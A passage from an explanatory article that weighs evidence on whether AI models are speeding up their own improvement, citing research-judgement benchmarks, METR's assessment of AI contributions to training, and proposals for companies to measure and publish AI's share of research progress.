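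Similar models did overturn a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, most likely because proofs can be checked. A wrong proof contains an error that someone can point to, so a system can discard bad attempts and keep going. There is no comparable test for whether a chart is cluttered or a research question is dull. Epoch's tasks reflect what one organisation wants from its staff, so they are a weak guide to research in general. But choosing a question and noticing a suspicious result are part of almost any research, including research on AI.

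These weaknesses may not last. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one attempt. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison in which people and Claude models made decisions about AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the people 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though choosing between given options is easier than thinking of them.

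### Has any system become better at making the next improvement?

Newer models are better than older ones at AI research. They write more of the code and make better research decisions, and METR thinks they probably caused most of the recent acceleration. But recursive self-improvement also requires that the older models' work made the newer ones better at research. If people found the improvements, the models would be getting better without having improved themselves.

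There is little public evidence for that step. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon. If METR's 80 per cent is roughly right, AI was already improving its successors by making people faster, and those successors then made people faster still. This is a feedback loop, but people were still part of every round, and nobody has published a measurement of how much one round adds to the next.

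Companies could measure this more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much more research people do with a more capable model. A company could give its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, each with the same number of people and chips, and compare how much the two groups improved the next model's training. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per unit of capability was rising towards 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI produces and how fast their algorithms are improving. Anthropic has at least some of these figures, because METR saw estimates of its algorithmic progress but could not describe them.
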